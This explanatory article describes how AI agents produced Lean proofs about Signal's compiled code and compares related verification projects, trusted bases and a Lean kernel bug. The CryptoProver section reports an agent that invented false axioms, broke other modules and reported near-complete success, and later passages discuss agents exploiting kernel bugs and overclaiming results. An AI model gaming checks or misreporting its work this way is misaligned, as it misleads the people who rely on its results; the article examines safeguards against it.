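Errors in those instructions are a bigger worry. If the model gave the wrong result for a rarely used shift instruction, the agents could prove something that is true of the model but not of the chip. Lean cannot detect this because it has no access to a chip. People who build processor models usually guard against such errors by running the same instructions on real hardware and comparing the results, or by working from the machine-readable specification that Arm publishes. Outsiders can apply both checks to DeepMind's semantics, which is part of the public release. An independent comparison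 with real hardware would be worthwhile because the whole result depends on these 8,000 lines, and it would not require access to Gemini Carbon.

A model that gives only the results of instructions also leaves out how long they take. Cryptographers want code to be "constant-time", meaning that its running time does not depend on secrets, but the Signal proofs do not cover this property. Proving it involves comparing runs of the same program with different secrets, and Mazzucato and colleagues developed a logic for such comparisons on realistically modelled machine code.

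### Source code or machine code

Most verification work on protocols like Signal's covers only the design, not the program that implements it. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) describes this gap as a common problem with verification tools.

Signal Shot aims to close the gap at the level of source code. Slides from Lean (2026) describe it as a public "moonshot" to verify Signal. The Beneficial AI Foundation funds it, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. The plan is to translate libsignal's Rust code into Lean with Aeneas and then prove the translation correct.

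Signal Shot faces the same specification problem as AlphaProof Code. Its first stage, according to slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, includes security properties and abstract models of the protocol and the attacker, and covers PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR, the post-quantum ratchet. Both projects use Lean and DeepMind has published its specifications, so Signal Shot could compare them with its own. If the two groups' separately written definitions of "secure" agreed, that would be better evidence that they are right than another review by either group. The groups are also connected through CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. Its steering committee includes Chaudhuri, Kohli and Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who has presented Signal Shot's plans.

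Proofs about source code are easier to write and more widely useful. One proof about the Rust code applies to Android, iPhones and desktop computers, provided that the compiler translates the code correctly for each.

Compilers can break security properties while following their own rules. For example, source code may overwrite an old key with zeros, but if the program never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the overwriting as unnecessary and leave the key in memory. Rust programmers have ways to prevent this, but a proof about the source does not show that they worked. A proof about the machine code can show this if its specification covers leftover secrets. The Signal proofs do not fully address the problem, since anoni.net lists "other secrets in memory" among the things outside their scope.

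*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two further reasons for working on machine code: a complete model of the machine can be smaller than one of a programming language, and the same method works for programs from many languages and compilers. Leip's team proved results about a whole Linux process running on x86, an instruction set that most desktop computers use and that is harder to model than some newer ones.

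Lean proofs about compiled code are older than the current AI models. Goldberg, Levit and colleagues (2023) extended the compiler for Cairo, a language for blockchain programs, so that users could prove in Lean 3 that the compiled code computes what it should. They could change the compiler to help with the proofs, whereas DeepMind's team used the unmodified output of the standard Rust compiler. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. AI proofs about machine code therefore already existed by November 2026, and the Signal work is new because its theorems are about a conversation between two people with an attacker in between.

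CryptoBap, Nasrabadi's framework, comes closest to AlphaProof Code in this respect. It explores the possible paths through the compiled program, extracts a model of the protocol from them, and passes it to existing protocol analysis tools. Nasrabadi's thesis also covers leaks from the processor's internal workings. AlphaProof Code does not cover them, but it keeps the whole argument in Lean, so one kernel checks everything from the instructions up to the security theorem.

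Each approach needs a correct specification, and each has its own list of further things to trust:

| Project | What it verifies | What else one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signal Shot | Rust source code | Aeneas's translation into Lean, and the compiler |
| CryptoBap | ARMv8 or RISC-V machine code | The processor model, the extraction of the protocol model, and the tools that analyse it |
| AlphaProof Code | AArch64 machine code | The processor model, and the specifications of the cryptographic functions |

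For the file that DeepMind verified, machine code was the better choice because it replaced trust in a very large compiler with trust in a processor model that a few experts can read. But when libsignal is updated, a small change to the source can move code around throughout the compiled file, and proofs that refer to particular addresses or registers may stop working even where the program's logic is the same. Source-level proofs should survive more of these changes. This matters little if agents can repair old proofs with little work. If they have to write millions of lines again for each release, Signal Shot's approach will look more attractive for software that changes often.

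## How the prover agents divided and wrote the proofs

Once the specifications were settled, the prover agents could choose how to prove each theorem. Antipov reports that the provers were Gemini agents, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had helped prepare the specifications.

The provers were also largely free to choose how to divide the work. A large theorem depends on many helper facts, or lemmas, like `rev_append` in the reversed-list example. Nobody has to approve these, because agents can't prove a false lemma, so it cannot end up in a finished proof. Ho and colleagues rely on the same principle in their work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. People review the specifications and the main theorems, and agents write the intermediate statements.

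The primary source on how the provers divided the theorems among themselves is the section on proof synthesis by Chaudhuri and colleagues. News coverage has few details. Other groups have published detailed accounts of agents doing similar work, which show the problems a team of provers has to solve, though DeepMind may have solved them differently.

### From a function to a finished proof

Ho and colleagues walk through a small function from ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. It finds the remainder after division by 3329 without doing a division, which would be slow. In Rust, it looks roughly like this:

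```rust
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let q = (*x * 1_290_168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - q * 3329;
}
```

The number 1,290,168 is 2^32 divided by 3329, rounded up. Multiplying by it and then shifting right by 32 places, which divides by 2^32, is therefore almost the same as dividing by 3329. If `x` is 5000, the product is 6,450,840,000, the shift gives 1, and 5000 − 3329 leaves 1671, the correct remainder. The rounding can make the function fail for numbers above about two million, but the function is meant only for numbers below 2 × 3329.

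Aeneas, the tool that translates Rust into Lean, turns this into a function that takes a number and returns a number. Here is a simplified version that leaves out overflow:

```lean
def reduce (x : Nat) : Nat :=
  x - (x * 1290168) / 4294967296 * 3329

theorem reduce_correct (x : Nat) (h : x < 2 * 3329) :
    reduce x = x % 3329 := by
  unfold reduce
  omega
```

The theorem assumes that `x` is small enough (hypothesis `h`) and concludes that `reduce` returns the remainder, written `x % 3329` in Lean. The proof replaces `reduce` with its definition and uses the `omega` tactic for the arithmetic.

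Rust code can stop with an error, called a panic, when a result doesn't fit in 64 bits, so in the real Lean translation each operation that could panic returns either a value or a failure. The theorem has to rule out failure as well. The proof is still only two lines. One tactic steps through the operations and leaves three goals: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the answer is right. Another tactic proves all three.

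A tag on the theorem adds it to a database of facts about functions. When an agent later verifies a function that calls `reduce`, it can use the theorem without looking inside `reduce` again. This lets agents build a large proof one function at a time.

The wording of these contracts affects whether other agents can use them. Suppose one agent proves the theorem above, and another needs it for a caller that might pass in 7000. The function handles 7000 correctly, but the theorem does not cover it, so someone has to prove a more general version or show that the caller never passes in such a number.

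Agents on the SymCrypt project write most of this intermediate material, including the contracts for internal functions, and repair proofs when the Rust code changes. Microsoft says the engineers now spend their time designing specifications, improving the automation, reviewing theorem statements and steering agents that have not finished.

### The same function in machine code

A compiler might turn `reduce` into nine AArch64 instructions. This version is an illustration and does not come from the Signal program:

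```
ldr  x1, [x0]            // load the number from memory
mov  x2, #0xafb8         // build 1290168 in two steps
movk x2, #0x13, lsl #16
mul  x2, x1, x2
lsr  x2, x2, #32         // shift right by 32
mov  x3, #3329
msub x1, x2, x3, x1      // x1 - x2 * x3
str  x1, [x0]            // store the remainder
ret                      // go back to the caller
```

The arithmetic is the same as before, but the theorem now has to cover much more. At the start, register `x0` must hold the address of the number, and the program must be allowed to read and write there. Afterwards, the eight bytes at that address must hold the remainder, and every other byte of memory must be unchanged. The function overwrites `x1`, `x2` and `x3`, so the theorem must also state that the caller's other registers are intact and that execution continues in the right place. The Lean translation of the Rust code needs none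 of these conditions, because there `reduce` takes a number, returns one, and cannot affect anything else.

Memory causes a large share of the extra work. This small Lean example treats memory as a function from addresses to values:

```lean
def write (mem : Nat → Nat) (a v : Nat) : Nat → Nat :=
  fun b => if b = a then v else mem b

theorem read_other (mem : Nat → Nat) (a b v : Nat) (h : b ≠ a) :
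    write mem a v b = mem b := by
  simp [write, h]
```

After the program writes `v` at address `a`, address `b` still holds its old value only if `a` and `b` are different. Someone has to supply that assumption, `h`, each time. On a real processor, an eight-byte value occupies eight addresses, so the proof has to show that two ranges do not overlap. A program that keeps 50 values in memory has 1,225 pairs of ranges. Proofs usually group memory into regions to avoid checking every pair, but then the agents have to define and track the regions. Rust's memory rules settle most of these questions for proofs about source code, but the compiled file doesn't contain those rules, so a proof about it has to establish the same facts again.

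Each conditional jump splits the program's possible behaviour in two, so twenty independent jumps in a row give more than a million paths. A prover can avoid following every path by finding a fact that holds where the two sides of a jump rejoin, and continuing from there. Rust also checks at run time that a program does not read past the end of a list, and the compiler turns many of these checks into jumps. For each of these jumps, the proof has to show that the error branch never runs, or cover what happens if it does.

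A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true on every pass. ML-KEM works with lists of 256 numbers. For a loop that applies `reduce` to all of them, a suitable invariant is that the first `i` numbers are already reduced and the rest have not changed. In machine code, the invariant must also state where the list is, which register holds `i`, and what the loop doesn't change. Finding a good invariant takes some thought because it must be true and strong enough to prove the next step.

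Compilers also remove some of the structure that makes proofs reusable. To make a program run faster, a compiler often copies a short function into each place that calls it, then rearranges each copy to fit the surrounding code. A proof about the source code needs one theorem about that function, while a proof about the machine code may need a separate argument for each copy.

The Signal proofs average about 46 lines per machine instruction, while the SymCrypt project has about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust. A line of Rust often becomes several instructions, so the real gap is larger. The comparison is rough, because the Signal proofs also contain the security argument but don't follow every instruction of the cryptographic functions. Some of the length may be repetition, because the agents' proofs don't need to be short if no person is going to read them.

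Long proofs have stopped similar projects before. *Keel* (2026) mentions ExoBPF, which tried to attach proofs to small programs that run inside the core of the Linux operating system. The proofs turned out very large, and the project ended. Proof length is a bigger problem for ExoBPF than for Signal because the operating system needs the proof when it loads the program, while Signal's users never need to load the proofs. Signal's 6.5 million lines of proof mostly add work for the people who check or maintain them.

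### Dividing a large proof among agents

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a useful comparison, CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for some of its cryptography. CryptoProver uses Verus, a Rust verifier in which specifications and proofs are written alongside the program. People supply the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of basic facts. The agent writes the internal contracts and the proofs that connect the public contracts to those facts.

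CryptoProver divides the library into modules, and a fairly simple Python program goes through them in a fixed order. Each attempt on a module starts with a new session of Claude Code, a general coding agent. The agent receives the module, a list of what still needs proof, relevant material from related modules and notes on errors from earlier attempts. It can search for existing lemmas in several ways, including by meaning, so that it doesn't prove the same thing twice or invent facts it could have looked up.

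After each round of edits, the Python program runs Verus and decides whether the module is finished, regardless of the agent's own opinion. If the agent reports that a module is too complicated, a later attempt gets more time and instructions to split the work into named lemmas. If the agent reports that one of the internal contracts is false, it has to produce a counterexample that the machine can check; otherwise, the module goes back in the queue as a hard one.

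The modules fit together because Verus checks each against the contracts of the modules it depends on. An agent can change an internal contract, but every module that relies on it must still pass. The public contracts stay fixed, so an agent cannot weaken the overall result to make it easier to prove.

Working through modules in order avoids many conflicts, but much larger teams are possible. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents had produced the first complete formal proof, which Anthropic published two months earlier. AlphaProof Code was therefore not the only team of agents writing very large proofs in the autumn of 2026,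 though proving a theorem in number theory is different work from verifying a compiled program.

Failed attempts are hard for a team to handle because they can have several causes. The lemma may be false. For example, `reduce` does not give the correct remainder for every 64-bit number, so a prover can spend hours trying to prove that it does, and splitting the lemma into smaller ones won't help. The version for numbers below 6658 is true, but a prover might fail to prove it because it hasn't noticed how the rounding works, in which case a hint would be enough. Sometimes the lemma is fine but the plan that requires it is wrong.

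*Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) reports that existing systems mostly can't tell these cases apart, and may keep splitting lemmas within a bad plan until the budget runs out. In Maestro, a prover that fails must report why. A coordinator that sees the whole proof then helps the prover, corrects the lemma, or replaces that part of the plan. When Maestro verifies newly written programs, a counterexample can also send the program back for repair.

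Using Claude Opus 5, Maestro found its own proofs of 34 of 48 theorems in the arXivLean benchmark, while the same model in Claude Code did so for 19. Tsoukalas and colleagues had found that a simple loop with a strong model was enough for the Erdős problems they compared. Maestro's result suggests that coordination can still help a lot when a proof has many parts, as the Signal proofs do.

### Proofs that only looked finished

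CryptoProver's developers openly describe how an early version went wrong. They took a copy of curve25519-dalek that people had already verified and removed every proof, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After a run that took 52 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's checks.

A manual audit then found that 11 of the "proofs" rested on axioms that the agent had invented. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Ten of the 11 were false for some inputs. They made claims about a function's output without connecting that output to the function. A version of this mistake for `reduce`, written in Lean, would be:

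```lean
axiom reduce_fact (x r : Nat) : r = x % 3329
```

The agent presumably means `r` to be the result of `reduce x`, but the line doesn't specify that. As written, it means that every number `r` equals the remainder of every number `x`. Setting `x` to 0 and `r` to 1 gives 1 = 0, from which an agent could prove anything in Lean.

In five other cases, the agent completed its own module but broke proofs elsewhere. Neither problem showed up when Verus checked the module the agent was working on.

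The agent was told not to add axioms or break other modules, but nothing enforced these rules. It was also told not to change the specifications, and the software did check that rule, which held through all 451 rounds. The developers responded by adding automatic checks for the other rules, eight in total. One rejects new axioms, and another rechecks every file the agent edited. The agent also can't read old proofs from the project's version history, because that would be copying. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper does a related job for the Signal proofs.

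Every invented axiom that the developers traced came from a long session, in which the agent kept rereading a growing record of its own work. In new sessions, the same model wrote and proved corrected versions of all 11 facts for $45. So the model could already do the work, and the developers needed to fix how the software managed its sessions.

Other failures were more mundane. Some files were missing from the list of targets. A new session gave up too early because of notes about past failures. The software sometimes counted a round that had hit a usage limit as a real failed attempt, and a session that ran out of budget halfway through an edit could leave a file worse than before. Such problems would matter in any project that runs agents for days, including one as large as libsignal.

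### What each project proved

The three projects have agents doing similar work, but their theorems are about different things:

| Project | Code verified | What the main theorems establish | What checks the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | AArch64 machine code of a program built around libsignal | Security properties of a conversation between two people | Lean's kernel |
| SymCrypt | Rust source code of cryptographic algorithms | The code follows the published standard and does not panic | Lean, including some compiled tactics outside the kernel |
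| CryptoProver | Rust source code of curve25519-dalek and an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher | The code meets the contracts for its public functions | Verus, with an automatic logic solver |

SymCrypt and CryptoProver verify the kind of mathematical routine that AlphaProof Code takes as given. These routines, such as computing a remainder, usually have a clear right answer. AlphaProof Code had to reason from individual instructions to what an attacker can learn or forge, so its provers needed to connect several kinds of argument.

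The agents save a great deal of time, though the published times aren't directly comparable. Three people had spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek. CryptoProver's main run took 11.4 hours and cost $467 in model fees, and the result passed all 2,031 Verus checks when its developers rechecked it on a clean machine. But the run started with the public contracts and the trusted facts already in place, and the earlier, failed campaign had already shown the developers what to fix.

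Ho and colleagues report that verifying one component of ML-KEM took about six months early in their project. By September 2026, an agent on the same project needed about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, plus a few days of human review. Both the tools and the agents had improved, and Ho and colleagues don't try to separate the two effects.

Because Signal uses curve25519-dalek, CryptoProver's proofs could in principle fill part of the gap that AlphaProof Code leaves, but they could not be used as they stand. CryptoProver's theorems are in Verus and concern Rust source code, while the Signal proofs are in Lean and need facts about compiled code. Someone would have to check that CryptoProver's contracts match DeepMind's specifications of the same functions, then either trust the compiler for that part of the program or have agents prove the compiled routines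 correct too.

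## What makes a proof count: the Lean kernel, the gatekeeper and what must still be trusted

The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about libsignal, and DeepMind's experts closely re-examined only about 1% of the codebase. The reason to believe the rest is that every proof must pass two checks. Lean's kernel checks that each step follows from what came before, and the gatekeeper checks that the finished proof proves the statement people approved.

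### What the kernel does

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "natural number". Checking a proof then means working out an object's type and comparing it with the statement. This theorem says that if `p` and `q` are both true, so are `q` and `p`:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The assumption `h` is a proof of `p ∧ q`, so `h.1` is a proof of `p` and `h.2` is a proof of `q`. The pair `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` is therefore a proof of `q ∧ p`, which matches the statement. Lean rejects `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because its first part is a proof of `p` where a proof of `q` is required.

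Commands like `simp` often build enormous objects, but the kernel checks them piece by piece, without using an overview of the argument. A proof of a million lines therefore takes longer to check than one of ten lines but is no less certain.

The rules themselves could in principle be faulty, as those of early set theory were. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them by considering the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Type theory, the kind of logic behind Lean, avoids this contradiction by making such a set a syntax error, as Hales explains.

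Lean's logic is exactly as safe from contradiction as ZFC, the standard set theory that most mathematics relies on, extended with an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin, shows that Lean and this extended set theory can also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Claims about what a program does with its bytes can in principle be written as such statements, so Lean's logic is one of the safer things that the Signal result depends on.

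### What the gatekeeper adds

The kernel checks whatever theorem a file contains, even if it is not the one requested. It also accepts new axioms without proof. A file can therefore pass the kernel without containing the result its author promised.

The gatekeeper closes this gap. Chaudhuri and colleagues' rule is that the provers' work counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

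Lean has a public tool for the same job, called Comparator, though DeepMind's gatekeeper may work differently inside. According to Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user supplies a "challenge" file with the statements and a "solution" file with the proofs. If Comparator accepts the solution, each listed theorem is guaranteed to have the same statement as in the challenge, to use no axioms beyond a permitted list, and to have been accepted by the kernel.

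A comparison of two statements has to include every definition they rely on, because redefining `rev` changes what `rev (rev xs) = xs` means without changing its text. A statement about Signal's security relies on thousands of lines of definitions.

The list of permitted axioms normally contains Lean's three standard ones. One of them lets a proof pick an object once it has shown that such an object exists. An axiom check would have caught the 11 axioms that CryptoProver's agent invented in its early run. It also catches unfinished proofs, because Lean records a `sorry` as an axiom.

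These checks matter more when AI writes the proofs. Training rewards a model for work that passes, and models sometimes pass a check without doing the intended task, as CryptoProver's agent did. If the gatekeeper checks everything that matters, nobody has to judge whether an agent is honest or confused.

### What one still has to trust

According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that must be trusted because the proofs do not justify them. The result also depends on the kernel, the cryptographic building blocks, and the phone or computer that runs the program. Programmers call all of this the trusted base.

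| What one has to trust | What would follow if it were wrong |
|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions, about 18,000 lines | The theorems would be true, but would promise something other than what readers think |
| AArch64 semantics, about 8,000 lines | The theorems would describe an imaginary processor, and a real one might run the same program differently |
| Lean's kernel | A "proof" might establish nothing |
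| Cryptographic building blocks | An attacker could read or forge messages without contradicting any theorem |
| Environment | The program could run correctly and still leak messages, for example because its keys were easy to guess |

A mistake in the specifications does more damage when more theorems depend on it. A wrong definition of forward secrecy would spoil the theorems about that property, but a wrong definition of the attacker could weaken almost everything, because nearly every security theorem mentions the attacker. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the definitions that the most theorems share.

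Relying on the cryptographic building blocks means trusting that the code for each routine computes what it should, and that the underlying mathematical problem is hard, so that an attacker cannot, for example, work out a secret key from the matching public key. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers believe they are because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. A proof about a messaging protocol therefore usually shows that the messages are private if these problems are hard. If someone finds a fast way to solve one of them, the theorem is still true, but it no longer shows that the messages are private.

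The program depends on its environment, for example, to make encryption keys unpredictable, and EconoTimes reports that the paper excludes key generation. From 2006 to 2008, a mistake in the Debian version of Linux left its encryption software with only about 32,000 possible keys of each type and size. Attackers could try them all, although the encryption method itself was sound. A similar fault on a phone would expose Signal messages even if all of DeepMind's proofs and specifications were right.

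The operating system is also part of the environment. It has to load the right file, keep other programs out of the code's memory, and carry out the code's requests correctly. The theorems do not cover a stolen or infected phone. Spyware, for example, can read messages off the screen without breaking any encryption. Encryption still protects messages from anyone who controls only the network, so a commenter on Schneier's blog goes too far in quoting the saying that without security at the endpoints "you've got worse than nothing".

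### The kernel bug of July 2026

A soundness bug is a mistake that makes a proof checker accept a false statement. Lean's kernel turned out to have one in the summer before the Signal announcement.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

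Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was not valid. The proof passed because the kernel failed to make a check on certain data-type definitions. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

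The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust that many people use to double-check proofs. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had skipped, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which had since been fixed. The proof exploited both that bug and the official kernel's missing check.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against independent checking. Two days after the fix, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that independent checking still works, because defeating it took a different bug in each of two programs, but that users need up-to-date versions of both.

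Later evidence supports de Moura on this point. OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The model found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. But because these came from a deliberate search, we can't infer from them how often a second kernel would catch a bad proof in everyday use.

Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In systems like HOL Light, the kernel contains only a few basic principles, and everything else, including data types and recursive functions, is built from them outside the kernel. This is laborious, but mistakes in that outer layer cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types, and the July bug was in that part. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, so a smaller kernel reduces the risk without removing it.

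The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the release note for the fix, says the bug could be exploited even when using Comparator. This is important for AlphaProof Code because a gatekeeper is only as reliable as the kernels it runs. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, an invalid proof can have exactly the right statement, so comparing statements and counting axioms doesn't help.

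This bug is unlikely to affect the Signal proofs. The fix came out more than three months before the announcement, and the project took four weeks, so the team could have used a repaired version throughout. Lean projects normally record their version in a small file, so anyone can look it up in the repository. An ordinary proof also wouldn't run into the bug by accident, because another part of Lean catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel.

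An agent would have to make a deliberate effort to exploit such a bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and has written one of its newest checkers, says he has not yet seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. But he also says in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026. The same ability would let an agent exploit a bug that nobody has reported, so the absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring.

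The best answer is a checker with its own proof of correctness. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included four extra kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One is Breitner's con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under his close supervision. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary sets, so it can never accept a proof of `False`.

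That proof still relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that the underlying set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could also make con-leche run incorrectly. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages.

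Running these kernels on the Signal proofs may take some effort, but the proofs' length should not be an obstacle. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. De Moura warns that the current method for outside kernels does not scale to the very largest projects, some of which exceed 10 million lines. The Signal proofs fall between these sizes, and the Lean community has already used con-leche on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than twice as long.

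### Buzzard's four questions

Two days after DeepMind's announcement, Kevin Buzzard published a post on Xena with four questions about the phrase "the proof is checked in Lean". He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. His questions apply equally well to software.

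**Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?** Buzzard's example is a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when `n` is at least 3. It is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this kind of mismatch "specification risk" and assign responsibility for it to people.

Buzzard also discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is the successful proof. That makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition would most likely make the theorem false. A successful proof is much weaker evidence for the definitions in a security theorem, because a definition that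 makes the attacker too weak makes the theorem easier to prove.

For Signal, the main evidence on this question is the review by DeepMind's own experts. Outsiders can read the same files, and they would spend their time best on this question.

Checking whether the code compiles is mechanical, but a large project needs a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Signal proofs are half as long but may still be too much for a laptop.

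Compiling also isn't enough if the build leaves out the file containing the main theorem, a point on the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*. Anyone who downloads the repository could check for this and also count the lines of proof, which the blog post by Kohli and Chaudhuri reports inconsistently. Its summary line gives "over three million lines", while the post itself says over six million. The smaller figure may be left over from an earlier draft or count only part of the material.

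The gatekeeper checks that the code proves the theorem as stated, and DeepMind reports that every accepted proof passed. Outsiders can check this without relying on DeepMind's gatekeeper by running a tool like Comparator, with the published specifications as the challenge and the published proofs as the solution.

**Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** The practical test is to run other kernels on the proofs and see whether they accept them too. This could be the quickest of the four questions to settle, since it needs a big computer but no knowledge of cryptography.

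Most of the public answers therefore still come from DeepMind. As of mid-November, no outside reproduction was known, so the only known machine checks of the proofs were those DeepMind had run itself.

A much smaller case suggests where problems are likely to turn up. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI agents checked its own 26 Lean files against Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the site had said they did not use. The most common fault was in the English descriptions, where thirteen sentences claimed more than the files proved. The site was checking its own work, and its files are tiny next to DeepMind's, but overclaiming is just as easy with Signal, because "Google proved that Signal is secure" is shorter than any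 accurate description of the theorems.

### Proofs that nobody reads

When Schneier wrote about the Signal proofs, a regular commenter, Clive Robinson, asked who was going to read them. He noted that a paperback has about 10,000 lines and doubted that anyone could take in six million. He also worried that language models do badly on things not in their training data.

By Robinson's measure the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, and he is right that nobody will read them. Nobody needs to read them to find out whether the steps are correct, because the kernel checks this better than a person, who would get tired and skip lines. The kernel also addresses the worry about training data. A model may write bad proofs when the material is unfamiliar, but the kernel rejects them. If a proof passes, it doesn't matter whether it came from understanding, luck or a thousand failed attempts.

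The objection is stronger for the 26,000 trusted lines. Someone could realistically read these, since they would fill fewer than three paperbacks, but they are dense, and few people know enough about cryptography, Lean and ARM processors to judge them all. A few independent readers of these lines would raise confidence in the result more than any number of people sampling the proofs.

Robinson's question about taking it all in also matters because a good proof can show why something is true. An engineer who understood why libsignal is secure would know which changes are dangerous, but millions of lines of machine-written Lean do little to help anyone understand that. Some of the length is probably avoidable. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. But even at a tenth of its present length, the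 libsignal proof would be too long to learn much from.

Mathematicians had a similar argument over the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that relied on long computer calculations. After several years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales and his collaborators then produced a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. It settled the matter even though hardly anyone has read it, because the remaining doubts could only be about the proof checker and the statement. The same reasoning largely applies to the Signal proofs, which are thirteen times as long. But a mathematician can check the statement of the Kepler conjecture in an afternoon, while the statement that Signal is secure takes up most of those 26,000 lines.

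## What the agents proved about Signal, and the test with two old bugs

Chaudhuri and colleagues name four properties that the agents proved about a conversation between two people: handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the agents proved ten theorems. One property can require several theorems, for instance one for each type of attacker.

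### Where the keys come from

All four properties depend on how the two phones make and delete keys, which *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) describes in detail.

For the PQXDH handshake, Bob's phone leaves these public keys on the server: a long-term identity key, a signed key that the phone replaces from time to time, a post-quantum key and, if any are left, a single-use key. Alice's phone combines these with its own keys to get three or four conventional secrets and one post-quantum secret, then hashes the secrets into one starting key. An attacker needs all of the secrets to compute that key.

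The Triple Ratchet turns the starting key into a separate key for each message. While one person is sending, it works like this:

```
chain key 0  →  chain key 1  →  chain key 2  →  ...
     ↓               ↓               ↓
message key 0   message key 1   message key 2
```

Each arrow is a one-way calculation. Chain key 0 yields both chain key 1 and message key 0, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from those to chain key 0. The phone deletes each key after using it. When the other person replies, the phones mix in a fresh secret and start a new chain. Messages sometimes arrive out of order, so a phone may have to keep the key for a message that hasn't arrived yet.

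### The four properties

In these examples, Eve is an attacker who controls the network between Alice and Bob.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | Eve records the first exchange between the phones but cannot work out the key they agreed on |
| Authentication | Eve sends Bob a message in Alice's name, and his phone rejects it |
| Forward secrecy | Eve steals the keys on Bob's phone in June but cannot decrypt the messages she recorded in May |
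| Post-compromise security | Eve copies Alice's keys on Monday, the phones exchange new secrets on Tuesday without interference, and Eve cannot read Wednesday's messages |

Forward secrecy protects the encrypted messages that Eve recorded on the network, but if Bob's phone still stores the May conversation, Eve can read it there.

Post-compromise security has more than one definition. Cheval and colleagues point out that two earlier computer-aided analyses of Signal proved a weak version, in which the attacker has to stay passive from the theft until the later message. In their own version, the attacker has to be passive for only one step in between. DeepMind's reported condition, that the attacker does not interfere at the next key update, looks closer to this stronger version.

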